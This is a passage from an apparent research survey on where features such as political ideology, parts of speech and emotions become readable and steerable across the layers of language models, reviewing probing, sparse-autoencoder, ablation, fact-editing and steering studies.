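Kim and colleagues report that the most predictive attention heads are mainly in the middle layers. That fits Llama-2 and Mistral, but Vicuna's best heads are often later, even though Vicuna is a retrained version of Llama-2. In each model, the scores of the ten best heads differ by only about 0.02, so identifying a single best layer would mean little. As with Eichin's attention scores, weaker results from late heads wouldn't mean that the residual stream had lost the information.

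The correlations look very high, but a probe could get most of the way there by knowing only the party. Suppose that each party has half the lawmakers, that every Republican is to the right of every Democrat, and that the probe separates the parties perfectly. If its predictions correlate with the true order inside each party at $r$, the overall rank correlation is

$$\rho = 0.75 + 0.25\,r$$

A probe that separated the parties but ordered each party's members at random would still score 0.75. Under these assumptions, Llama-2's 0.854 corresponds to a within-party correlation of about $r = 0.42$, so the probe has learned something about who is moderate and who is extreme, though much less than one might infer from 0.854 alone. Probes trained on shuffled scores reached only about 0.15, and small neural networks did about as well as linear probes.

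Since the prompt contains little besides a name, the models might have memorised facts about each lawmaker. Kim and colleagues tested this by applying the same probes, without retraining, to prompts that named 400 news outlets. Predictions from the 32 best heads correlated with human ratings of the outlets' slant at 0.72 to 0.80. The direction therefore isn't limited to Congress, but the outlets were also familiar names, so the models might have memorised facts about them too.

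The team then steered the models by adding the probes' directions to the most predictive heads while the models wrote short statements on nine issues, such as abortion and immigration. GPT-4o rated the statements from conservative to liberal, and its ratings of 21 of them agreed closely with the average of ten human raters. The correlation between steering strength and the text's slant was 0.607 in Llama-2 and just under 0.4 in the other two models.

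In Llama-2, steering layers 1 to 21 produced the effect, with a correlation of 0.540. Steering layers 22 to 32 had almost no effect (−0.022), although one of the ten best heads for reading ideology is in layer 26. The first range is too wide to show where ideology starts to affect the text, but steering the last third of the layers seems to come too late to change the text's ideology.

### European politicians and a control with names

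Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeated the test on 695 members of the European Parliament from 1999 to 2004, using scores that other researchers had calculated from the members' votes in much the same way. Nourji tested the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The best heads were again in the middle layers, but they reached correlations of only 0.415 to 0.667, compared with 0.833 to 0.881 for the US Congress of 2019 to 2021.

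The age of the data can't be the main reason, because members of Congress from 1999 to 2005 scored nearly as high as recent ones. Nourji suggests that the models have probably seen less English text about European politicians.

A control in the same study shows how much of the US result the names alone can produce. Nourji asked the models to reverse the letters in each US politician's name, a task with no political content. Probes for ideology still reached 0.771, 0.682 and 0.692. An ideal probe given only the party would reach a similar 0.75, so the models appear to retrieve a politician's party even when the task doesn't require it.

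Nourji also compared which heads did best on each test. The rankings for the two parliaments correlated at 0.85 to 0.92, while each correlated with the ranking for the letter-reversal control at only 0.48 to 0.62. Nourji takes this as support for a partly shared structure for ideology. However, the two parliamentary tests used almost the same prompt, and the control used a different one, so the shared heads might retrieve any fact about a politician in a prompt of that form. Probing for something like year of birth with the original prompt would be a better control.

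### The reader's position and the text's

Steering can show whether a direction represents the politics of a text or of whoever is judging it. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, learned directions from lawmakers' DW-NOMINATE scores, as Kim and colleagues had done, and steered the same three models that Nourji later used. GPT-4o-mini wrote 240 short policy statements in the name of real lawmakers, and each steered model labeled them as liberal, neutral or conservative.

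If the direction represented the ideology of the text, steering left should make the model label more statements liberal. Llama-3.1 mostly did this. Llama-2 instead labelled more statements conservative, as if it were judging them from a position further left, and Qwen usually did the same. The procedure therefore seems to have found something like a speaker's position in Llama-2 and Qwen, and something closer to a text's position in Llama-3.1. The measured effects were correlations over only seven steering strengths, so they are better evidence of which way the labels shifted than of how much.

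The directions had less effect when the models had to predict whom a liberal or conservative voter would choose. Zhang concludes that models represent political ideology in several partly separate ways, which is a reason not to expect it to become readable at a single depth.

*Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) compared how several decoders represent personas with different values and beliefs, including liberal and conservative ones, and found large differences only in the final third of the layers. The size of a difference is better evidence of where a persona is dominant than of where it is readable.

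### More than one left and right

A single left-right label can hide disagreements, since a party may favour both redistribution and strict border control. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses four scales: equality versus free markets, global versus national interests, liberty versus authority, and progress versus tradition. GPT-4o wrote left- and right-leaning statements about 970 news events, so the paper mainly studies the ideology of texts.

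The probes read the last token after a cue, "The leaning is". In Llama3-8B, accuracy began to improve clearly at layer 5 and was high from the middle layers onwards, much like Tam's profile. The best accuracy was 0.92 to 0.99, depending on the scale. The cue helped, probably because it prepares the model to name a leaning exactly where the probe reads.

Vocabulary may account for part of this success too. The instructions to GPT-4o included terms such as "progressive tax", "deregulation" and "border control", which its statements may repeat. Hu and colleagues also tested the probes on statements from a political quiz and a media-bias website. Probes for the four separate scales stayed accurate, while one trained on a single left-right scale did worse. The four probes' accuracy on these outside statements is better evidence of a general feature than high accuracy on GPT-4o's statements.

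They argue that the four scales separate as depth increases. At layer 8, the direction for economic equality, a left-wing position, had a similarity of 0.85 to the direction for state authority, which they class as right-wing. At layer 28, it was −0.17.

The method behind those directions finds the direction along which the differences between left- and right-leaning activations vary most. In an early layer, that variation could reflect something non-political that all the statements share, which would make the directions similar without any political confusion. The method was also much worse than trained probes at classifying statements. Its best accuracy averaged 0.84 in Llama3-8B, compared with 0.96 for the probes, and in several smaller models it was close to chance.

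Hu and colleagues had the most success steering models from intermediate layers. In one test, they steered Mistral-7B to the right on a question about taxing the rich and converted each layer's vector into likely next words. The most likely words became negative, but in the last two layers they were replaced by "subject", the start of "subjective question". Layers near the output can therefore hold a political leaning that the answer doesn't express.

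### Late, or from the middle on?

The depths below are not directly comparable, because the studies used different labels and read different vectors.

| Study | Model | Whose ideology | What the probe read | Where it did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tam | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 32 layers | The author's | Last token's vector | Near its maximum from layer 14 (relative depth 0.44) to the end |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama3-8B, 32 layers | The text's | Last token after a cue | High from the middle layers on |
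| Kim and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-chat, 32 layers | A named politician's | Attention heads at the end of the prompt | Mostly layers 14–18 (0.44–0.56) |
| Kim and colleagues | Mistral-7b-instruct, 32 layers | A named politician's | Attention heads at the end of the prompt | Mostly layers 11–18 (0.34–0.56) |
| Kim and colleagues | Vicuna-7b, 32 layers | A named politician's | Attention heads at the end of the prompt | Layers 14–29 (0.44–0.91) |
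| Nourji | Three chat models, 28 or 32 layers | A named European politician's | Attention heads at the end of the prompt | Middle layers |

These results suggest that ideology becomes readable from the middle layers on, rather than only in late layers. It also doesn't clearly appear later than less abstract features. Bogdan's probes for analogies between objects peaked at relative depths of 0.36 to 0.54 in a smaller Llama model, and party becomes easy to read at about the same relative depth in Tam's model.

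Ideology may be readable even before the middle layers, because all the probes in the table were applied to the end of a tweet, statement or prompt. Van Koevering and Field averaged vectors over each text and could detect gender-associated wording at layer 1. Party might be just as readable there with the same method. To show that such an early result reflected ideology, a study would need left- and right-leaning texts with the same topics and vocabulary, by authors who were not in the probe's training data.

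## What do individual features look like at different depths?

Some researchers study a single unit by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and looking for what those texts have in common, rather than choosing labels and training probes to predict them. Several such studies describe a progression from word forms in the lower layers to meaning or context in the higher ones, though some of that progression may come from how people and models describe the units.

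### Neurons in the feed-forward blocks

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, examined the units inside feed-forward blocks. Leaving out constant terms, such a block computes

$$FF(x) = f(xK^\top)V$$

Here $x$ is a token's vector and $f$ is a function such as ReLU. Each row of $K$ responds to some pattern in $x$, and the stronger the response, the more of the matching row of $V$ the block adds to the stream. A unit, or neuron, is one row of $K$ and the matching row of $V$.

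The model had 16 layers with 4,096 units each and was trained on Wikipedia articles. Geva and colleagues picked ten units per layer at random. They measured each unit's response to every beginning of every sentence in the training data ("Landlords", "Landlords raised", "Landlords raised rents" and so on) and kept the 25 beginnings that produced the strongest response in that unit. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that at least three of the 25 shared. They classified each pattern as shallow, such as a repeated phrase, or semantic, such as a common topic.

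The students found at least one pattern for every unit, and 3.6 on average. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, while semantic ones were more common in layers 10 to 16.

| Layer of the unit | What its top texts had in common | Students' label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They end with "substitutes" | Shallow |
| 6 | They concern the military and end with "base" or "bases" | Both |
| 10 | Somebody or something is part of a group | Semantic |
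| 13 | They end with a time range | Semantic |
| 16 | They concern television shows | Semantic |

Another student might have judged the layer-13 unit differently. One of its top texts ends "from 11:00 am to", which could be called a shallow pattern of clock times and prepositions. Only one student judged each unit, so we can't tell how often two would have agreed.

In a further test that needed no judge, Geva and colleagues removed the last token from the texts that most strongly activated each of 1,600 units. This changed the units' responses less in upper layers. Upper units therefore depend less on the current word, but this doesn't show that they are abstract. By the upper layers, attention has mixed many earlier words into each vector, so a unit that simply detected "television" anywhere in the sentence would also keep responding.

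Upper units were also more closely connected to the next word. The researchers turned each unit's row of $V$ into scores for the vocabulary and checked whether the top word matched the word following the text that most strongly activated the unit. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. The researchers point out that the lower layers may just produce outputs in a form that the output matrix cannot decode.

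In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, for neurons that track any of more than 100 features, from parts of speech to programming languages. They used linear probes, each limited to a few neurons and sometimes to just one.

Many early neurons responded to a large set of unrelated word sequences. No single neuron represented "social security", but a combination of them could identify it. For example, if one neuron responds to "social security" and "prime minister", and another to "social security" and "interest rate", only "social security" activates both. If each phrase activates a different pair, 100 neurons can distinguish 4,950 phrases, as long as two phrases rarely occur at once. Researchers call this superposition. The weights suggest that the first quarter of the feed-forward layers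 use it substantially more than the rest.

In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to respond to broader context, such as whether a text is Python code. They caution that they can't show such a neuron responds to nothing else. A neuron that responds to context also isn't necessarily tracking something abstract. A few characters are often enough to recognise Python, so the neuron may track a fairly superficial property of the whole passage.

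### A dictionary for every layer

One neuron can respond to many patterns, so researchers often label SAE features instead. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) suggests that the gain in interpretability may be small.

To train an SAE for a layer, a researcher runs the model on a large collection of text and saves the vectors from that layer's attention output, feed-forward output or residual stream. The SAE learns its dictionary from those vectors alone, and the researcher repeats the process for each layer. Llama Scope, a public collection, contains 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. Each dictionary has its own numbering, so feature 500 at layer 4 is unrelated to feature 500 at layer 5.

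Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, used existing SAEs for the feed-forward outputs of all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B. Each SAE had 131,072 features, of which at most 32 could be active for a token. From these roughly two million features, they selected 540 that were specific to one of 15 languages. Each was active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in its language, and less than half as often in any other language.

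GPT-4.1 then wrote a description of each feature from the 40 examples that activated it most strongly. To check a description, a model used it to predict which of 100 examples activated the feature. Half of the examples did, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The median accuracy was about 0.75. Labelling and checking all 540 features cost about $50, which is one reason researchers now use models for this work.

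Andrylie and colleagues summarised the descriptions of the English features as follows.

| Layers | What the features respond to, according to the descriptions |
|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | Punctuation, function words such as "the", word parts and common short phrases |
| 4 and 8 | Longer phrases and clauses that express an action, state or relationship |
| 15 | Lists, formal or conversational style, discourse structure and the flow of dialogue |

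A similar progression is reported in the other 14 languages, with some exceptions. A Thai feature for "Thailand" appears at layer 5. In Russian, a layer-10 feature picks out names, while the features in layers 13 to 15 still deal mostly with parts of words.

Features that belong to one language are most common in the middle and late layers, whereas features shared by nine or more languages are concentrated in the early and middle layers. If features simply became more abstract with depth, we would expect the opposite, because a feature that works in both Thai and German is further removed from the words on the page. The researchers prefer an account from earlier work, in which a model converts words into language-independent meanings and then back into words for the output. This account also fits the finding by Rizwan and colleagues that token identity fades and then partly returns.

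### How descriptions can produce a hierarchy

The summary of the English features leaves out part of what the later layers contain. Andrylie and colleagues state that many concepts from early layers remain in later ones and that they concentrated on what was distinctive in the deeper layers. Punctuation features could therefore outnumber style features at layer 15 without appearing in the summary. The English results also rest on few features, fewer than the average of 36 per language.

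A labeller may also tend towards abstract descriptions. GPT-4.1 described one layer-15 feature as responding to numbers, dates, conjunctions, punctuation and proper nouns, "often used to organize, enumerate, or specify information" in formal writing. Without the last part, this would sound much like a description from layer 0. We can't use the accuracy check to decide which version is better, because "formal writing" and "dates, commas and conjunctions" would predict many of the same activations.

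A labeller's preference for abstract wording creates an apparent hierarchy only if it affects the labels of deep features more than those of early ones, which could easily happen here. In one sentence the researchers analysed, the features at layers 0 to 2 responded to particular words and commas, while those at layer 15 were active across almost the whole sentence. A labeller can describe the early features by listing words, but has to write something general about a feature that responds to nearly everything. Researchers could test for this by checking how well a plain list of words predicts each feature's activations. If the list predicts them as well as a label like "conversational style" does, the feature may be no more abstract than the list.

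The strongest examples can also be unrepresentative. Each language had at least 40,000 tokens, and each feature was active on more than a tenth of them, so the 40 examples made up at most 1% of its activations. When the checking model predicted that a feature would be active, it was right 85% of the time, but it found only 64% of the cases where the feature was active. Andrylie and colleagues attribute the missed cases to the focus on top examples, which left weaker activations out of the descriptions. In an extreme case, a layer-8 feature belonged to Japanese by their criteria but responded very strongly to Bulgarian word parts. Tam's labels for partisan features have the same weakness because they were based on the top 30 tweets.

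The features an SAE finds also depend on which vector it is trained on. A feed-forward output contains only what one block adds to the stream, so an SAE trained on layer 15's output may not find information about a comma that layer 2 added, even if it is still in the stream. A progression across these SAEs may therefore show what each block adds, but it reveals little about what the stream contains at that depth.

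### Following a feature from layer to layer

Researchers can check whether a feature persists by looking for pairs of directions with high cosine similarity in the dictionaries of different layers, since a feature that the stream carries forward should keep roughly the same direction. According to *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025), earlier research found that most features in the stream stay relatively unchanged across layers. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) reports that separate SAEs for each layer often learn redundant features. Both papers suggest that persistence is normal, though they also describe early features as low-level and later ones as high-level.

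Few features persist across layers in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) found that only 2% to 3% of the features at any layer matched a feature at the next one. Of the features at layer 0, 98.2% were present in at most three layers, and none lasted past layer 11. Biological databases offered an interpretation for 59.6% of the features present in at most three layers but only 3.7% of the longer-lived ones, so a study that looked only at features with clear labels would miss most of those that persist. Language models may behave differently because they are trained on text rather than gene activity.

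Some apparent losses of features occur because two SAEs rarely learn the same dictionary, even from the same vectors. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared dictionaries from the same model that were equal in size but differed in how many features could be active at once. With a match defined as a similarity of at least 0.7, 76.0% of features matched in dictionaries of 512 features, 72.0% in dictionaries of 4,096 and 50.3% in dictionaries of 32,768.

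A comparison between layers needs a baseline from two dictionaries for the same layer. If 50% of features match between two dictionaries for layer 5, and 45% match between layers 5 and 6, very few features have vanished. The matching rule also affects the result. One common method gives each feature a different partner, choosing the pairs with the highest total similarity, so even features with no real counterpart get one. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that two versions of this method can agree on the partners even if few of the pairs are closely aligned.

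A crosscoder avoids matching by learning one dictionary for several layers at once. It combines the vectors $h^\ell$ from all the layers into a single list of feature strengths $z$, then rebuilds each layer's vector with that layer's own directions:

$$\hat{h}^\ell = W_{out}^\ell z + b^\ell$$

Training keeps the following sum small:

$$\sum_\ell \lVert h^\ell - \hat{h}^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j \sum_\ell \lVert W_{out,j}^\ell \rVert$$

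The two terms are the usual SAE penalties for errors and for active features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. $W_{out,j}^\ell$ is feature $j$'s direction at layer $\ell$, and its length shows how much the feature contributes there. If the lengths for one feature are 0, 0.9, 1.0, 0.8 and 0 at layers 1 to 5, the feature appears at layer 2 and vanishes after layer 4. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares a feature's lengths at two training checkpoints on a scale from 0 (the feature belongs to one checkpoint) to 1 (it belongs to the other), and the same calculation works for two layers.

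The number of features found to persist across layers depends on how the crosscoder was trained. *fmxcoders* (2026) argues that the standard design fails to learn features that span many layers. Its alternative randomly hides layers during training, which makes single-layer features less reliable for reconstructing the vectors, so training favours features that span several layers. This may reveal persistent features that other methods miss, but it also makes the finding of persistence less independent of the training method.

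*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes another option, the cross-layer transcoder, which is meant to separate new features from old ones. A feature found at layer 3 can help explain the feed-forward outputs at layer 3 and every later layer, so the dictionary at layer 10 doesn't have to represent the same information again as a new feature. Training these models takes a lot of compute, and the amount grows with both the number of features and the number of layers.

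### One concept, several peaks

A concept can persist even if its direction changes. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, studied this with seven concepts, including credibility, negation and sentiment, in 35 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 250 pairs of contrasting texts for each concept. At every layer $l$, Henry measured how far apart the two groups of activations were:

$$S(l) = \frac{\lVert \bar{h}_A - \bar{h}_B \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_A + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_B)}}$$

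The separation $S(l)$ at layer $l$ is the distance between the two groups' average vectors divided by the typical spread within a group. If the averages are 3 apart and the spread is 6, the separation is 0.5. $S(l)$ often had more than one peak across the layers. A "concept allocation zone" is the stretch of layers around a peak, and the zones together cover the whole network.

Henry compared the direction between the two averages at an early peak with the direction at a late peak, in 34 combinations of concept and model. Their mean cosine similarity was between 0.12 and 0.41, depending on the concept, which is well above the 0.02 expected for random directions but far below the 0.7 that counted as a match between dictionaries. A researcher who compared only the two peaks would conclude that one feature had disappeared and another had appeared.

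Henry can't tell whether these are two features or one whose direction gradually turns. Suppose a feature's direction turns by 15 degrees per layer. Its directions in neighbouring layers then have a cosine similarity of 0.97, but those five layers apart have a similarity of only 0.26. Matching one layer at a time would track the feature throughout, while comparing distant layers directly would miss it.

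If early layers hold surface features, the early peak might come from individual words and the late one from their combined meaning. Henry therefore predicted that the early direction would be closer than the late one to the model's input vectors for related words, such as "reliable" and "dubious" for credibility. But the cosine similarity was about 0.02 at both peaks, with no significant difference between them (n = 34, p = 0.82).

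The result counts against a simple version of the layer order, but it is weak evidence, as Henry acknowledges. The test was small and exploratory. More importantly, an early feature could depend on which words occur without pointing towards any word's input vector, because several layers of processing may lie between them. Attention alone could cause this, because Henry used the last token's activations and attention transforms whatever it moves there. For example, if the vector for "reliable" starts as (1, 0) and arrives as (0, 1), a feature that detects only that word has a similarity of 0 to the word's input vector. Henry suggests better tests, such as measuring which words in the text contribute to each peak, or blocking attention to see whether the peak survives.

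The study also predicted that concepts would come in a similar order in different models. The original version of May 2026 reported a median rank correlation of 0.473 between each model's order and the overall one, with a positive value in all 26 models. Henry could not reproduce this result and withdrew it in August. In the revised analysis of 29 models, the correlation depended heavily on which peak counted as a concept's location. The median was 0.05 when each concept's depth came from the zone with the highest combined score for prominence, coherence and width, but 0.43 when it came from the tallest peak. A larger companion study, which also used the tallest peak, found 0.404 for 17 concepts.

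## Is a feature used at the depth where it can be read?

A feature is often not used at the depth where a probe can read it. A probe learns its own way to read a layer, and later blocks may read the same vector differently. Suppose a token's vector is (3, 5), where the 3 encodes the text's support for rent control, and every later computation gives the 3 a weight of zero. A probe can read the stance perfectly even though the model doesn't use it. Only an intervention can reveal this, such as changing the 3 to −3 and finding that the output stays the same.

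### Removing a property from BERT

*Amnesic Probing* removes a property, such as part of speech, from BERT-base's activations in rounds. The researchers train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations, then delete the directions it relies on. Other directions may still reveal the property, so they train a new classifier on what remains and delete its directions too. They stop when a new classifier is at most one point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. BERT then predicts words from the edited activations.

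As a control, the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions. The table gives the results for the last layer as percentages. BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and it normally predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
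| Grammatical dependencies | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that is readable but unused. The probe identified the start of a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing, yet removing this information slightly improved BERT's predictions. With the word hidden, removal lowered accuracy by only about a point more than random deletion. The result for dependencies provides very little evidence, because the method deleted 738 of the vector's 768 directions, and deleting random directions was almost as harmful.

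Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with importance (p = 0.87). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because six properties are very few and the damage depends partly on how many directions the method deletes. If we rank the properties by how much more harm their removal did than random deletion, the correlation rises to 0.58, which is still not significant. The result for phrase boundaries is better evidence that a good probe score doesn't guarantee that the model uses the property.

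How much a model uses a feature can also vary between types of words. When the word was hidden, removing part-of-speech information from the last layer cut accuracy from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns.

The researchers then removed properties from one layer at a time and ran the remaining layers. With the word visible, removing part of speech at layer 11, the peak mentioned earlier, lowered performance by 41 points. With the word hidden, removing it had the largest effects around layer 3 and at layer 12. Probes could read part of speech accurately only towards the end of the network in that condition, so a property can matter well before it is easy to read.

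Later layers sometimes rebuild what an ablation removes. With the word visible, removing part of speech from any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points. Removing it in the second half of the model lowered their accuracy by 17 to 46 points. The method deletes only linearly readable information, so a later layer may recover the property from what remains in the same vector or from other tokens. An early ablation with little effect is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't need the property there.

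### Deleting and swapping whole layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted one layer at a time, or swapped two neighbouring layers, in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They then compared each altered model's predictions with the original ones on a million tokens of text. The altered models generally kept 72% to 95% of the original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. This suggests that a layer doesn't strictly need the finished work of the one below it.

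The exceptions were at the ends of the network. Deleting or moving the first layer was disastrous in every model. Swapping the last two layers was also disastrous in Pythia, but left GPT-2's predictions mostly unchanged. In an earlier test, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) similarly found that only the first layer was crucial.

In the middle of the model, swapping two neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting one. This makes sense if neighbouring layers often work independently. Suppose layer 10 reads the first number in a vector and writes to the third, while layer 11 reads the second and writes to the fourth. They can run in either order. If layer 11 had to read the third number, layer 10 would have to run first.

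Lad and colleagues proposed four stages based on these results and other measurements. One of the other measurements was the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's vector to see which next token the model would predict if it stopped there.

| Stage | Rough position | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Join tokens into words and names | Attention focuses more on the five previous tokens; deleting the first layer is disastrous |
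| Feature engineering | Up to about halfway | Build features from the context | Probing and patching effects grow in other studies; the logit lens shows little progress towards a prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | From about halfway | Turn features into likely next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common, peaking at a relative depth of about 0.85 |
| Residual sharpening | Last layers | Remove features and tokens that are no longer needed | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

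The stages are ordered more by the job they do than by linguistic level. Lad and colleagues write that features move from shallow syntax to richer meaning during the second stage, but they cite other studies for this and don't test it themselves. They also stress that the stages overlap and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

The swaps rule out a chain in which every layer depends heavily on the one just below it. But each swap moves a layer by only one place, so the layers might still have to come in a rough order. Layer 20, for example, might depend on something that layer 5 produced.

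### Does harder work happen deeper?

If deep layers build on simpler results from earlier layers, we should also expect problems that take more steps to use deeper layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found no sign of this in the pretrained models it tested.

The experiments mostly used the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B and ten maths word problems. One experiment skipped a layer for all tokens up to some point in the text and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect on later tokens, apart from a few special layers near the top. But the second half still mattered for predicting the next token at the current position. The logit lens's predictions also began to approach the model's final prediction around mid-depth.

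The direction of the layers' outputs relative to the residual stream changed at about the same depth. Through much of the first half, the outputs tended to point against the stream, which suggests that layers were erasing information. From the middle onwards, they tended to point the same way as the stream and strengthen what was already there. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half gathers and combines information, while the second half mainly refines the next prediction.

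To test whether harder problems use deeper layers, they averaged the layer numbers, weighting each layer by its influence on later tokens. The average stayed about the same for questions that required more steps and for harder maths problems, with 20 examples at each level. The samples are small, and the measure excludes work that affects only the current prediction. Small transformers they trained from scratch on maths did use more depth for later steps, so the architecture doesn't make this impossible.

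In the same study, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the much smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model spread similar work over more layers. This is useful evidence for comparing models by relative depth rather than layer number, since Bogdan's results from two Llama models did not completely fit either scale. However, it comes from only one pair of models.

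Together, the two studies suggest that layers change role around the middle of the network, rather than each layer being more abstract than the last. They also suggest caution about features that stay readable up to the last layer. Tam's probe could still identify a politician's party from the last layer's vector for a tweet, but if Llama's late layers process tweets as they do maths, that information may have little influence on what the model writes afterwards.

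### Where a fact is and where to change it

Even two kinds of intervention can point to different layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared them on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer decoder, could complete correctly.

The first method, causal tracing, looks for the activations that carry a fact. After "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" lowered the probability to 0.001. The researchers then restored the original activations at one token in a few adjacent layers and measured how much of the lost probability came back. Tracing locates the fact in the layers where restoring the activations recovers the most probability.

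The second method, ROME, edits the weights of one feed-forward block to make the model give a new, false answer. If tracing showed where to edit, edits should work better at layers with a stronger tracing effect. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

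This is partly a ceiling effect. Edits achieved an average score of 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. The 94.7% probably comes largely from the last layer's poor results. However, tracing was also a poor guide when Hase and colleagues used another model, another dataset and other measures of success. They also tried related tasks, such as erasing or reinforcing a fact, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

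They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what the model gathers at others. Many layers could therefore store a given fact, even if only some actually do. They found this surprising because earlier work had suggested that reordering layers badly damages a transformer. Lad and colleagues later found that middle layers tolerate swaps with their neighbours, which makes their suggestion more plausible.

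Claims that a model uses a feature at a given layer therefore need as much care as claims that the layer encodes it. Causal tracing shows which activations are enough to restore an answer, while editing shows where changing the weights can change that answer. The study covered simple facts and models of up to six billion weights, so abstract features might behave differently.

### The best layer to read and the best layer to steer

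Steering allows a more direct comparison, because a researcher can probe a layer for a feature and also push the activations along a direction for that feature. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, did this for emotions in three models that process text, sound and images. They steered each model as it generated text and used a separate classifier to label the text's emotion.

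The best layer for reading emotion ranged from a relative depth of 0.29 to 1.00 across models, while the best layer for steering stayed between 0.48 and 0.74. In Qwen2.5-Omni, which has 28 layers, a probe read emotion best at the last layer. Steering towards joy at that layer raised the judged probability of joy by 0.02, the same as steering along a random direction of equal length. Steering at four layers between 10 and 22 raised it by 0.55.

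Wang and colleagues describe this as a 26-fold gap, but it compares one layer with four. A fairer comparison is with layer 18 alone, which raised the probability by 0.15, about seven times the effect at the last layer. With only 30 prompts, though, the 95% confidence interval just includes zero. They also call the best steering depth an architectural invariant, which is a strong claim to base on three models. In one of them, MiniCPM-o, the order was reversed, and the best layer for reading came before the best layer for steering.

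The gap between the best layers for reading a feature and the best layers for steering it may depend on training. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. In one of them, MDLM, a probe did best at layer 8, but steering worked best at layers 5 to 7. SEDD has the same architecture but a different training objective. Steering it at layers 8 to 10 shifted the results by 90.8 percentage points, compared with 38.8 at layers 5 to 7, and the paper reports no gap for this model.

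Steering a single layer can also fail to change a model's behaviour. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered at a layer where its probes did about as well as anywhere. Probes at that layer detected the change, but it disappeared a few layers later and the model's behaviour stayed the same. When a range of layers was steered, the change lasted to the output. This is one reason to be careful with Li and Subramani's experiment on inflection, which checked the effect of steering only with a probe.

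### Different directions for reading and steering

Finding the best layer doesn't settle which direction to use there. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of directions in three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Each direction has the form

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average activations for texts with and without the feature, $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within each group, and $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is small, the direction gives little weight to activations that vary a lot within the groups, which helps a probe. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction approaches the difference between the averages.

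In the earlier example, the difference between the Republican and Democratic averages was (2, 2), but the first number was much noisier than the second. Dividing each number by its variance gives (0.02, 8), so a good probe gives the first number almost no weight. If later layers use the first number anyway, steering along the probe's direction hardly changes it, while steering along (2, 2) changes it much more.

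Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that disturbed predictions on neutral text equally, so that no direction could do better just by disrupting the model more. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering directions in all three models were closer to the plain difference than the best probing directions. They also tested ten depths per model, and in 59 of the 60 combinations of depth, model and feature, the best steering direction was at least as close to the plain difference as the best probing direction.

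A gap between the best layers for reading and steering a feature can also mean little if the probe performs about equally well across many layers. In every model, the average AUC across the three concepts at a relative depth of about 0.44 was within 0.004 of the best layer's.

### Why the last layer can be readable but hard to steer

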